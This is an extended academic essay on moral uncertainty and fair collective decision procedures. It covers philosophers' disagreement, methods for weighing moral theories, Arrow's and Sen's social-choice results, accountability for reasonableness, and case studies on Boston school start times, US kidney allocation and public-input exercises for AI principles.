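People who argued over the UK's liver score could have accepted every prediction and still disagreed about whether to prioritise need, lifetime benefit or a fair innings. Whoever has to choose between those aims may also face moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral view is correct rather than about the facts.

### How far philosophers disagree

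Professional philosophers have not settled these questions either. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey from late 2020 that 1,785 philosophers completed, 23 per cent of those invited. One question concerned a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge.

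| Question | Share who accepted or leaned towards each answer |
|---|---|
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes (moral realism) 62%, no (anti-realism) 26% |
| Trolley | Switch 63%, don't switch 13% |
| Footbridge | Push 22%, don't push 56% |

Respondents could choose more than one theory, and many gave other answers. At least two in five would divert the trolley but did not endorse pushing the man, although both acts save five people and kill one.

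The philosophers surveyed agreed more about some practical questions than about theory. For example, 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible and 82 per cent thought early abortion permissible. A planner may therefore be able to settle a particular case without choosing a theory. The survey covered mainly English-language philosophy, and it is evidence of what philosophers believe rather than of what is true.

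### Whether disagreement shows that there is no moral truth

Some philosophers infer from such disagreement that there are no moral truths to find. The argument needs two premises:

1. Much moral disagreement would remain even if everyone knew the relevant facts, reasoned well and was free of bias.
2. If there were objective moral truths, people in those conditions would tend to agree about them.
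3. So there are no objective moral truths.

J. L. Mackie gave the best-known version of the argument in 1977. He argued that moral codes reflect ways of life, so that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021, revised March 2026) explains that this could be true whether or not there are moral truths. The argument therefore needs the second premise.

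Realists dispute the first premise by pointing to other causes of disagreement. Two people may disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about whether it deters murder. Self-interest also makes people resist moral views that would condemn what they do. Derek Parfit added that people have pursued ethics without religious constraints for only a short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement.

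Some disagreements are harder to explain away. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett studied a "culture of honor" among white people in the American South, which permits harsh responses to minor insults. They traced it to settlers from herding regions, where a reputation for violent revenge helped protect a family's cattle. John Doris and others argue that neither northerners nor southerners seem to have missed a fact. But nobody knows whether the two groups would still disagree after long, careful reflection, so the first premise is plausible but unproven.

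Realists could answer the second premise by holding that some moral truths are beyond our reach. A better reply is that we can know some moral truths, such as that pain is bad, while other moral questions are too hard or have no definite answer. Enoch points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* that realists claim only that some moral truths are objective. This considerably weakens the argument, but it does little to help a planner whose own question is disputed.

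The argument may also undermine itself. Competent philosophers disagree about the second premise too, so if lasting disagreement rules out truth, that premise isn't true either. Mackie's defenders can answer that ethics is a special case, but they then need a reason beyond disagreement for treating it as one.

It is easier to defend the more modest conclusion that disagreement gives people a reason to be less sure of some of their moral views. Sarah McGrath argues that you do not know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than to think you are. This may not apply to every famous controversy, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Boespflug from 2025 suggesting that several have clear majority positions, but it does apply to the rest. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) add in *Moral Uncertainty* that people who claim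 to be 98 per cent certain of something are wrong about 30 per cent of the time, and that there is no reason to expect better in ethics.

### What "ethically sound" can mean

If one planner says maximising total QALYs is ethically sound and another denies it, what they disagree about depends on what moral claims are.

| View of morality | What it means to call the objective sound |
|---|---|
| Realism | It fits moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks |
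| Relativism | It meets the standards of the speaker or the speaker's society |
| Constructivism | People would agree to it through a suitable procedure |
| Expressivism | The speaker is expressing support for it, not describing a fact |

The planners can't both be right if realism is true, but they can be if relativism is true and they have different standards. In that second case, though, it is hard to see how they contradict each other. Some relativists answer, as expressivists do, that the planners' attitudes conflict because the health service cannot do what both of them want.

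Constructivists must say which procedure determines what is right, since Harsanyi and Rawls reached different principles from similar thought experiments. Philosophers sometimes assume that constructivism makes moral knowledge easier to explain, but *Notes to Moral Disagreement* (Tersman, 2026) cites a critical discussion of that assumption.

Expressivists can still criticise an objective for relying on a false forecast, or for conflicting with other things its supporters care about. They have more trouble explaining moral uncertainty, because they treat moral judgements as attitudes such as approval. Being 60 per cent sure that a policy is good is not the same as mildly approving of it, since someone can be quite certain that a policy is only slightly good.

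Some disputes are also about the meaning of the words used to state an objective. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called certain concepts "essentially contested", including art, democracy and social justice. People use them to express approval of something complex. They share some examples of it but weigh its parts differently, and they know that others dispute their use of the word. Two people who each call a different voting system more democratic are disagreeing, unlike two people who use the ambiguous word "bank", one for a lender and the other for the side of a river.

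"Fair" seems to be such a word. ProPublica and Northpointe both applied it to risk scores, and a court that defines fairness as equal predictive value sides with Northpointe but doesn't end the argument. Gallie thought people could argue rationally about these concepts even if nobody could prove their case, and that the competition might improve the thing they were arguing about. But long disputes sometimes end. People once argued seriously about whether slavery could be just, and hardly anyone does now.

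### The likeliest view or the best average

A planner who is unsure which moral view is right still has to choose. Suppose she has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 in one view and 0.4 in another. Under each view, each of her options has a score for choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it.

| | View 1 (credence 0.6) | View 2 (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
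|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Option B | 8 | 9 | 8.4 |

She chooses A if she acts on the most likely view, and B if she maximises expected choiceworthiness, which treats moral views the way expected value treats possible outcomes.

Acting on the most likely view is simple, but the result depends on how she counts views. Suppose she realises that view 1 has two versions, which agree about A and B but differ elsewhere, and that she has a credence of 0.3 in each. View 2 is now the most likely, so she must switch to B even though she has learned nothing about either option. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman propose treating two versions as one view only if she is certain that she will never face a choice where they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of someone who has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 forms of prioritarianism.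 This person would have to follow utilitarianism despite being 98 per cent sure that it is wrong.

She could instead choose the option most likely to be right. That is A, however she counts the versions. But this rule ignores how much is at stake, as a variation on Jackson's drug case shows. A doctor has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would give the woman a welfare of 50 or the chimpanzee 100, while splitting it equally would give each of them 49. The doctor thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

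| | Only the woman counts | Both count equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the woman | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Half each | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the dose seems the sensible choice, because giving all of it to one patient risks a much more serious wrong. But neither of the simpler rules would select it, because splitting is certain to be slightly wrong.

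### The missing exchange rate

The doctor can take an average because both views give the woman's welfare the same value, which sets a common scale. The planner's two views may share nothing that could set such a scale. If she divides all of view 2's scores by ten, they still rank B above A and represent view 2 just as well. But B's expected score falls to 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 5.16, below A's 6. In general, if she multiplies view 2's scores by k, B has the higher expected score only when k is more than a third, and she can't work out k from either view.

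We can't always set the exchange rate between two theories by finding something they value equally, such as saving a life. MacAskill and colleagues show that this fails for utilitarianism and a form of prioritarianism that adds up the square roots of years lived, because the rate depends on whose life we use. Suppose a drug would give a 16-year-old nine more years. The utilitarian gain is 9 and the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, so if the two gains are equally valuable, one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian ones. If the drug instead gave a 64-year-old nine more years, the prioritarian gain would be only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit would be worth about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

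They nevertheless think that some comparisons between theories are meaningful, since people have clear intuitions about many such comparisons. This argument is convincing in the doctor's case, where the two views differ only about chimpanzees, but less so for theories that disagree about what morality is for.

### Giving each view an equal say

If no true exchange rate exists, the planner could choose one that favours neither view. Ted Lockhart proposed giving every view the same range of scores, for example 10 for its best option and 0 for its worst. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give every view's scores the same variance, and argue that only this gives views equal influence. If a view only ranks the options, they recommend the Borda rule, a voting method. In the rule's simplest form, an option gets one point for every option below it in a view's ranking, and the planner weights those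 points by her credence in that view.

When only A and B are available, all three methods treat the disagreement as equally serious for both views, so they choose A, which is favoured by the view with the higher credence. Suppose a third option, C, is added that scores 4 on view 1 and 8 on view 2. Both views rank C below B.

| Method | A and B only | With C added |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range | A 6, B 4 | A 6, B 8, C 3.6 |
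| Equal variance | A 0.2, B −0.2 | A 0.08, B 0.49, C −0.57 |
| Borda rule | A 0.6, B 0.4 | A 1.2, B 1.4, C 0.4 |

Adding C changes the best option from A to B under every method, although nobody who could have B would choose C. Defenders can reply that C provides information, because it shows that the gap between A and B is fairly small by view 1's standards and large by view 2's. That is a reasonable defence of the first two methods, but it is odd that this information should count only when C is available. The planner could instead scale each view against all possible options, but she would then have to decide how to count them.

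Another approach imagines the views as parties to a bargain. In one version, the planner chooses the option with the largest product of gains over what each party would get without a deal, using her credences as exponents:

(gain on view 1)^0.6 × (gain on view 2)^0.4

If both parties would get 0 without a deal, A scores 0 and B about 8.4. Dividing view 2's scores by ten shrinks every product by the same factor, so B still wins and the planner needs no exchange rate. But the result depends on what happens without a deal. If the alternative is a lottery that picks each view's preferred option with a probability equal to the credence in that view, the parties can expect 9.2 and 3.6. Neither A nor B gives both of them that much, so there is no deal. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt found the bargaining approach less prone to domination by extreme views but tentatively preferred maximising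 expected choiceworthiness.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a moral parliament, in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate over many decisions and then vote. Suppose the planner also has to choose between D, which scores 10 on view 1 and 8 on view 2, and E, which scores 0 and 9. View 1's 60 delegates could win both votes, so they would have no reason to compromise. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Without a deal, view 1's delegates then expect a total of 15.2 from the two votes and view 2's expect 12. Both sides do better by agreeing on B and D, which gives them 18 and 17.

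The moral parliament is attractive because it lets each view prevail on the decisions its delegates care about most. But a planner can't use it until someone specifies how the delegates bargain, which decisions are on the agenda and what happens if talks fail. Those rules can change the result, and the planner may have no neutral way to choose them.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes an AI planner that can rank moral theories in order of priority. In the paper's example, stealing insulin is best under utilitarianism and waiting is best under an absolute rule. If one theory ranks above the other, the planner needs no exchange rate between them, but the lower-ranked one can only break ties. If they rank equally, the planner needs another method to choose between them.

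*Accounting for Context* (2026) examines systems that adjust their credences in moral theories to suit the situation. It proves that a class of these methods can choose an option that every theory ranks below another available option. Suppose option F scores 8 on one theory and 1 on another, while G scores 10 and 2. G scores higher on both theories, but if the context leads the system to judge F mainly by the first theory and G mainly by the second, it will compare roughly 8 with 2 and choose F. A designer can avoid this mistake by using the same credences for every option in a choice.

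### Views with extreme stakes

Maximising expected choiceworthiness can also let a very unlikely view determine the choice. Suppose a man can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, on which lying scores 9.99, and 1 per cent in an absolutist view on which any lie is infinitely wrong. As with absolute duties under risk, the small chance of an infinite wrong outweighs the ten lives, so the method requires him to let ten people die. But he should also have some credence in a view on which letting them die is infinitely wrong. The method then can't rank his options, because each has an expected score that is either infinitely bad or undefined.

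Very large finite scores have a similar effect. A view with a credence of one in a thousand and a million points at stake adds or subtracts 1,000 points, which would far outweigh the scores of A and B.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts, since there is some tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They argue that whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it here too. This is a reasonable defence of treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but they admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution. They also suggest that absolutism may only rank options. If so, the Borda rule could be applied, and a view with 1 per cent credence could not outweigh one with 99 per cent.

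Limiting extreme views by giving every view the same range of scores also has a drawback. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that farm animals matter as much as people may conclude that factory farming is the most serious issue she faces. This method would treat that possibility as no more serious than an ordinary moral disagreement. The planner has to decide whether a view's high stakes are a reason to take more care or just result from how somebody wrote down its scores.

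### Whether uncertainty changes what one ought to do

The philosophers Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson object to the whole project because they think what people ought to do depends on which moral view is true, not on how confident people are in it. Weatherson argues that a good person cares about helping the needy or keeping promises, and that caring about doing right as such is a kind of fetishism. Harman argues that people who sincerely believe a wrong act is required still care too little about what makes it wrong, so their belief does not excuse them.

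MacAskill and colleagues reply to Weatherson that a good person can care both about particular things and about whether she is right to care about them. Someone who cared only about the particular things would have no reason to change when she discovered a moral mistake. They also describe a diner who would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally, and who thinks animals probably don't matter morally but isn't sure. Ordering the foie gras seems careless, because the risotto can't be the worse choice and may be the better one.

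In reply to Harman, they agree that certainty alone does not excuse anyone, and that Hitler would be to blame even if he was sure he was right. They defend only people like the doctor, who has considered the evidence and arguments as well as she can. This limit seems right. Harman and Weatherson may be correct about what makes an act right, but telling the doctor to "follow the true moral view" is as unhelpful as telling the rescuers to "block the shaft that holds the miners". She needs a method of deciding as well as a standard of rightness. No such method can justify unreasonable credences, so a slave-owner with little credence in the equality of human beings could apply it perfectly and still do terrible wrong.

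Moral uncertainty may also lead to an infinite regress. A planner who is unsure which moral view is right may also be unsure whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness or use the Borda rule, and then unsure how to deal with that doubt. MacAskill and colleagues answer that people cannot have doubts at infinitely many levels, so the planner can go up until she reaches a level where she has no doubt and follow the rule she finds there. They concede that this gives no answer to someone who doubts every rule she considers. They add that anyone with a theory of rational choice faces the same regress, so it is no special reason to ignore moral uncertainty.

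The planner can try several methods and a range of exchange rates. If B comes out ahead whenever k is above a third, and she can think of no good reason to set k lower, she can choose B without settling which method is best. If the answer changes within the range she finds reasonable, she should say so in her recommendation, because the method then contains its own moral judgement.

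## Fair procedures for choosing an objective when people disagree

A planner who is unsure about ethics can work from her own credences, but the members of a district council choosing w, the weight for visits by people with no other clinic, may each be sure of a different view. A fair procedure is a way of settling a disputed choice that those affected have reason to accept even when they lose. The council can still look for one, and voting is the obvious candidate.

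### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose three councillors rank the clinic's three possible sites.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Town | Junction | Valley |
| Bell | Junction | Valley | Town |
| Cole | Valley | Town | Junction |

Ames and Cole prefer the town to the junction, Ames and Bell prefer the junction to the valley, and Bell and Cole prefer the valley to the town. Every site loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting gives no ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. If the council votes on two sites, and then on the winner and the third, the site left out of the first vote will win. The chair can therefore decide the site by setting the order of the votes.

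Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn individual rankings into a ranking for the group, and set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives in full:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the group's ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
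- Weak Pareto: if everyone ranks x above y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences always become the group's.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when two or more people rank three or more options. Majority voting fails only the second condition. The Borda rule, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, fails the fourth. Suppose three councillors out of five rank the town first, the valley second and the junction last, while the other two rank the valley first, the junction second and the town last. The valley beats the town by 7 points to 6. If those two councillors move the junction to last place, the town wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank the town against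 the valley.

The two councillors may also have a reason to lie. If they like the junction least, they can get the valley chosen by falsely ranking the junction above the town. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, when at least three options can win, any rule that always picks one winner will sometimes reward a false ranking unless it is a dictatorship.

These results describe what can happen, but many real disagreements are easier to handle. If the council is choosing between a small, a medium and a large budget, each councillor may have a favourite and like other budgets less the further they are from it. With an odd number of councillors, majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, and the middle councillor's favourite wins. Discussion may help by getting people to order the options along the same line. Experiments in which people ranked options before and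 after group discussion fit that idea, but there have been few of them.

### Sen and the missing comparisons

Amartya Sen argued that Arrow's impossibility result depends on how little information Arrow's rules may use. Sen (1999) recounts in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that economists who accepted Lionel Robbins's attack on comparing people's happiness had to judge policies from each person's ranking alone, which left them with much the same information as someone counting votes. Measuring how strongly each person feels on a private scale doesn't remove the impossibility unless the scales can be compared between people.

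Suppose the planners could compare how well off each councillor's district would be:

| | Town | Junction | Valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames's district | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Bell's district | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Cole's district | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| Lowest level | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The districts rank the sites as their councillors did, but the cycle no longer matters. The valley has both the highest total well-being and the highest minimum, so utilitarianism and maximin both choose it. Utilitarianism requires comparing gains in well-being across districts, and maximin requires comparing levels. With those comparisons, both rules meet Arrow's conditions, restated for well-being.

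This answer suits a planner who wants to know which site would do most for people. It helps less when councillors disagree about whether a promise to the town is binding, because well-being scores do not measure that. The councillors may also disagree about whether the total or the minimum score matters more.

### Votes on linked questions

Councillors could vote on the reasons for choosing a site instead of ranking the sites. Suppose a planning panel agrees that it should build in the valley if and only if the valley has the greatest need and the greatest need should come first.

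| | Valley has the greatest need | Greatest need should come first | Build in the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars had noticed the same pattern in courts with several judges. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. When a group must judge two independent claims and whether both are true, no rule can at the same time work for any consistent views its members hold, always give complete and consistent results, count everyone equally and treat every claim in the same way.

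The panel could vote only on the two reasons and build in the valley, or vote only on the conclusion and build elsewhere. Choosing an objective amounts to voting on the reasons, because the group settles its aims and facts and then accepts whatever plan the optimiser returns. Most members may then dislike the plan even though none of them has changed their mind. Voting on reasons seems better when the group has to explain its decision to the losers, because it can give them reasons that a majority holds. But the panel should look at the resulting plan before committing to it.

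### The case for procedure

People can support the same rule for different moral reasons. A Catholic may support freedom of worship because she thinks faith must be voluntary, and a utilitarian may support it because persecution causes misery. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Such a consensus differs from a truce, which either side would break if it became strong enough.

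Rawls also held that citizens who impose basic laws on one another owe each other public justification, meaning reasons that people with different but reasonable views could accept. In the clinic example, the council could justify its choice to the townspeople by saying that the valley's residents have no other clinic within reach, but not by citing a religious text that many townspeople reject.

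The difficulty is that shared reasons often don't settle the question. Everyone may agree that unmet need and total visits both matter without agreeing on w. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin met this problem in the 1990s when they studied how American health insurers decided which treatments to cover. They proposed a standard called "accountability for reasonableness", which has four conditions:

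- Publicity: decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: those reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting needs within a limited budget.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge a decision, and decision-makers can change it when they learn more.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

UK liver patients took part in consultations about the transplant score, but consultation did not meet the third condition for a patient who had no right of appeal. The standard also cannot be used to show that a committee chose the wrong objective, since a committee that favours need and one that favours total benefit could both meet it. Daniels and Sabin would accept this limit, because they meant to explain why people should go along with a decision they still think is mistaken.

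### Fair principles for AI

The same reasoning appears in debates about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on appropriate goals or values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than try to identify the true moral principles for AI. Gabriel distinguishes this aim from building AI that simply follows instructions, intentions or preferences.

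Fair principles for choosing an objective might come from values that people already share, such as human rights, from what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society, or from a method of combining their views. Shared values may be too general to guide a particular choice. Harsanyi and Rawls both imagined people choosing without knowing their position, but they reached different conclusions. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always meet a few basic fairness conditions at once.

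Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and others tested the second route in 2023, in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who did not know their own position in the group more often chose to put the worst-off member first. This is some evidence that not knowing their position changes what people choose, but an experimental game has much lower stakes than a health budget.

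In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum had already objected to the third route. He pointed out that designers who want an AI system to follow society's views must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. These are ethical decisions, and the people whose views the designers collect cannot already have made them.

A deeper objection is that calling principles fair is itself a moral claim, so looking for fair principles does not avoid the question of which moral claims are true. Gabriel can answer this if he claims only that people are more likely to agree on what is fair between rival views than on the views themselves. That is plausible for a rule such as hearing both sides, but doubtful for a rule about abortion. In 2025 Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed the position further, arguing that merely following a user's intentions may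 not be adequately justifiable to the other people an AI assistant affects, and that developers should align AI with principles produced by fair processes.

### Boston's school timetable

In 2017 Boston's school district held a competition to optimise its bus routes and timetable, which affected nearly every family with a child in its public schools. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. The law professor Ellen Goodman describes the project in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). The aims included later starts for teenagers, who need the sleep, earlier finishes for young children, lower transport costs and a fairer spread of good start times. Under the old timetable, white students were the only racial group whose most common start time was between 8 and 9 a.m., and just 39 per cent of them had it.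 Under the new one, about 54 per cent of students in each major racial group would have started then.

The district's consultation reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, partly through 17 public meetings. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas, 2019) reports that the School Committee then approved the reform unanimously. The vote took place on 6 December 2017, according to the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018).

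Many families were furious when they saw the new times. The plan would have changed the start times of 84 per cent of schools, and some young children would have started at 7.15 instead of 9.30. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and parents carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, shelved the plan. According to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017), he told families that it had disrupted their schedules more than the district intended.

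The MIT team noticed that most of the critics came from richer areas, which suggests that they were defending a privilege. But civil rights organisations, including the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, also opposed the plan, because poorer households have less freedom to rearrange their working day. For elementary pupils, the plan also looks like levelling down, although older students would have gained. It would have made early starts more equal by making them more common in every group. According to GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017), 10 per cent of white, 27 per cent of Latino and 31 per cent of Black elementary pupils started before 8 a.m. under the old timetable, while just under half of each group would have done so under the new one.

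Goodman blames the process more than the algorithm. The consultation had not made clear how much individual timetables would change, families could not try out the model, and nobody had designed a way to appeal. The team could have run the algorithm again with more weight on stability, though the result would have been less equitable. She also accepts that too many families might have rejected the change however well the district explained it. One case cannot show which explanation is right. Boston kept the new bus routes, which saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, but it gave up as much as $15 million in further savings. The protests showed that the plan lacked support, but they did not show that the old timetable was fair. Chang still thought the old times contained "institutional inequities", according to WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*.

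### Ten years of argument about kidneys

The redesign of the American system for allocating donated kidneys ran from about 2004 to 2014. David Robinson summarises it in the panel discussion *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023), which shares its title with his book on the subject. About 100,000 people were waiting for a kidney. The first proposal was to maximise the years of life that patients would gain from the available organs.

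In February 2007, hundreds of people, including surgeons, nurses, data scientists, transplant recipients and living donors, met in Dallas to discuss a plan for allocating donor kidneys. An independent body that analysed the system presented charts showing that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would rise from 7 to 23 per cent, while the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, told the meeting that the plan would punish him for having looked after himself, because he had delayed his need for a transplant until an age at which he would have little chance of getting one.

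Other patients and advocates also objected, and the planners dropped the proposal. It would have favoured the young and people who were healthier to begin with, and the healthier people tended to be richer and whiter. A second proposal matched most kidneys to patients close to the donor's age. The federal government argued that this broke the law against age discrimination, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020).

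The kidney allocation system that began in 2014 was a compromise. It gives the youngest and healthiest kidneys to the youngest and healthiest patients, but everyone on the list keeps a chance, as Robinson explains in Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*. The system increased the total benefit without greatly changing each age group's chance of a transplant. Waiting time had previously begun when a doctor put a patient on the list, which helped people with good access to care. The designers let it begin when the patient first needed dialysis, even if they joined the list later. Transplant rates for different racial groups on the list moved closer together after this change.

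Robinson had expected officials seeking public input to collect opinions that people already held, but participants changed one another's minds about what would be fair. They could do so partly because someone had paid for forecasts, charts and plain-language summaries. In Boston, families had seen the effects on their own lives only after the vote.

The process still had serious gaps. Taking part required time and travel, which may have been too much for very ill or poor patients. The debate was about who on the list should get a kidney, and largely ignored who got onto the list. It also barely mentioned geography, although people's chances varied enormously between districts. Geography became an urgent question in 2017, when Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued over similar boundaries. Officials later replaced the fixed districts with circles around each donor's hospital.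 Robinson notes that the public deliberation had taken a decade, and a court then settled other key questions in a few days.

### Asking very large numbers of people

A ten-year consultation is impractical for most decisions, so researchers have tried to collect moral views from large numbers of people. The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues at MIT described in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare if its brakes failed. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and China. Some of the same researchers used data from 1.3 million of these visitors to build a system that predicts how each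 would vote on a new dilemma and then combines the predicted votes.

The visitors were volunteers, many of them young men, so they did not represent their countries. A better sample would not have fixed every problem, because visitors also tended to spare people of high social status and were less willing to spare a homeless person. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled in 2017 that cars must not choose between people by personal features such as age.

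AI developers have used smaller and more careful samples. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. About half of the resulting list overlapped with the "constitution" Anthropic had written for its chatbot Claude, and the list put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on the public list was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic later used a principle about disability from this exercise for Claude 3. CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that in June 2023 another 1,000 Americans ranked and suggested priorities for making AI safe, and that OpenAI had agreed in advance to respond to the results.

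In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its systems should behave. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time, and disagreed most over political speech, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

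The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons that had little to do with the document. Participants ranked replies to particular requests without having to weigh one principle against another, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI lists most of these limits, along with doubts about whether such an automated process is legitimate enough.

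Public input remains optional for the companies. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as one of several sources of feedback. When Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said it had asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments.

### Why a survey is not yet a justification

If a company adopts a principle because 80 per cent of people favour it in a survey, the survey explains the choice but does not give the other 20 per cent a reason to accept it. If the company asks five questions and the majority is 80 per cent each time, the same fifth of the population could lose on all five.

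Survey answers may also rest on mistakes. Someone who ranks a chatbot's replies in a few minutes may not have thought about how the same rule would affect a child or a person in crisis. The kidney debate changed people's opinions because they heard from patients like Grawe, and a questionnaire doesn't give them that chance. Surveys are still useful evidence because they can reveal that a developer's assumptions are unusual, or that a principle means something different in another country. To justify a choice with that evidence, the developer would have to say which answers it followed, why it set others aside, and how someone who disagrees can challenge the choice.

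### Whether a fair procedure is enough

Proceduralism is the view that a decision is acceptable because it came from a fair procedure. Critics say it relies on the kind of moral judgement it was supposed to replace. Counting everyone's vote equally assumes that people are equals, and Rawls's approach depends on deciding which views are reasonable. The critics are right, but defenders can reply that people who disagree about euthanasia may still agree that each of them deserves a hearing, so a procedure can rest on less disputed values than the decision it produces. This reply will not persuade someone who rejects equality altogether, but it is hard to think of any procedure that would.

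A procedure can also produce injustice. In the early 1960s, a hospital in Seattle had too few dialysis machines and asked a committee of local people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, to choose which patients would live. The committee had no clear rules, and reports suggested that it favoured men with jobs and families. The committee shut down after a public outcry. Publishing reasons in advance might have exposed that bias, but a majority can be openly unjust, for example by voting to exclude immigrants from treatment.

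The usual remedy is to protect some rights from the vote. Sen showed that this can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than an available alternative. In his example, two people, Lewd and Prude, could each read a scandalous novel. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody do so. If each decides only about his own reading, Lewd reads the book, although both would have preferred Prude to. Here the right seems more important than the shared preference, because each man's preference is partly about interfering with the other. But once some rights are protected, decisions are no longer justified by procedure alone.

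Some of those affected by a decision cannot take part in choosing its objective. The Moral Machine asked people how much animals matter, but that does not give animals a representative. People born in 2100 will live with decisions about climate and debt that they had no say in. Wales has appointed a commissioner to speak for future generations, and a council could appoint someone to argue for animals. Such advocates make these interests harder to forget. But they cannot ask future people or animals what they want, so they have to rely on a theory of what is good for those they represent.

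Finally, someone must choose the procedure, and that choice can decide the result, as the order of votes did for the three councillors. People could vote on the procedure, but they would then have to choose how to run that vote. In practice, they start from the institutions they already have. This is reasonable if people can change those institutions, but much less reasonable if those who lose under the current rules have no way to put changes to the rules on the agenda.

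Rights to appeal decisions and revise rules are therefore the best reply to several of these objections. An appeal can correct a mistake about one patient, and a revision can change a rule that treats a whole group badly. These rights help only people who know about them and have time to use them, and they come too late for a patient who dies under a rule that officials later withdraw. Where mistakes would be that serious, a council should show people what the rule would do to them before it takes effect, as the kidney planners did in Dallas.
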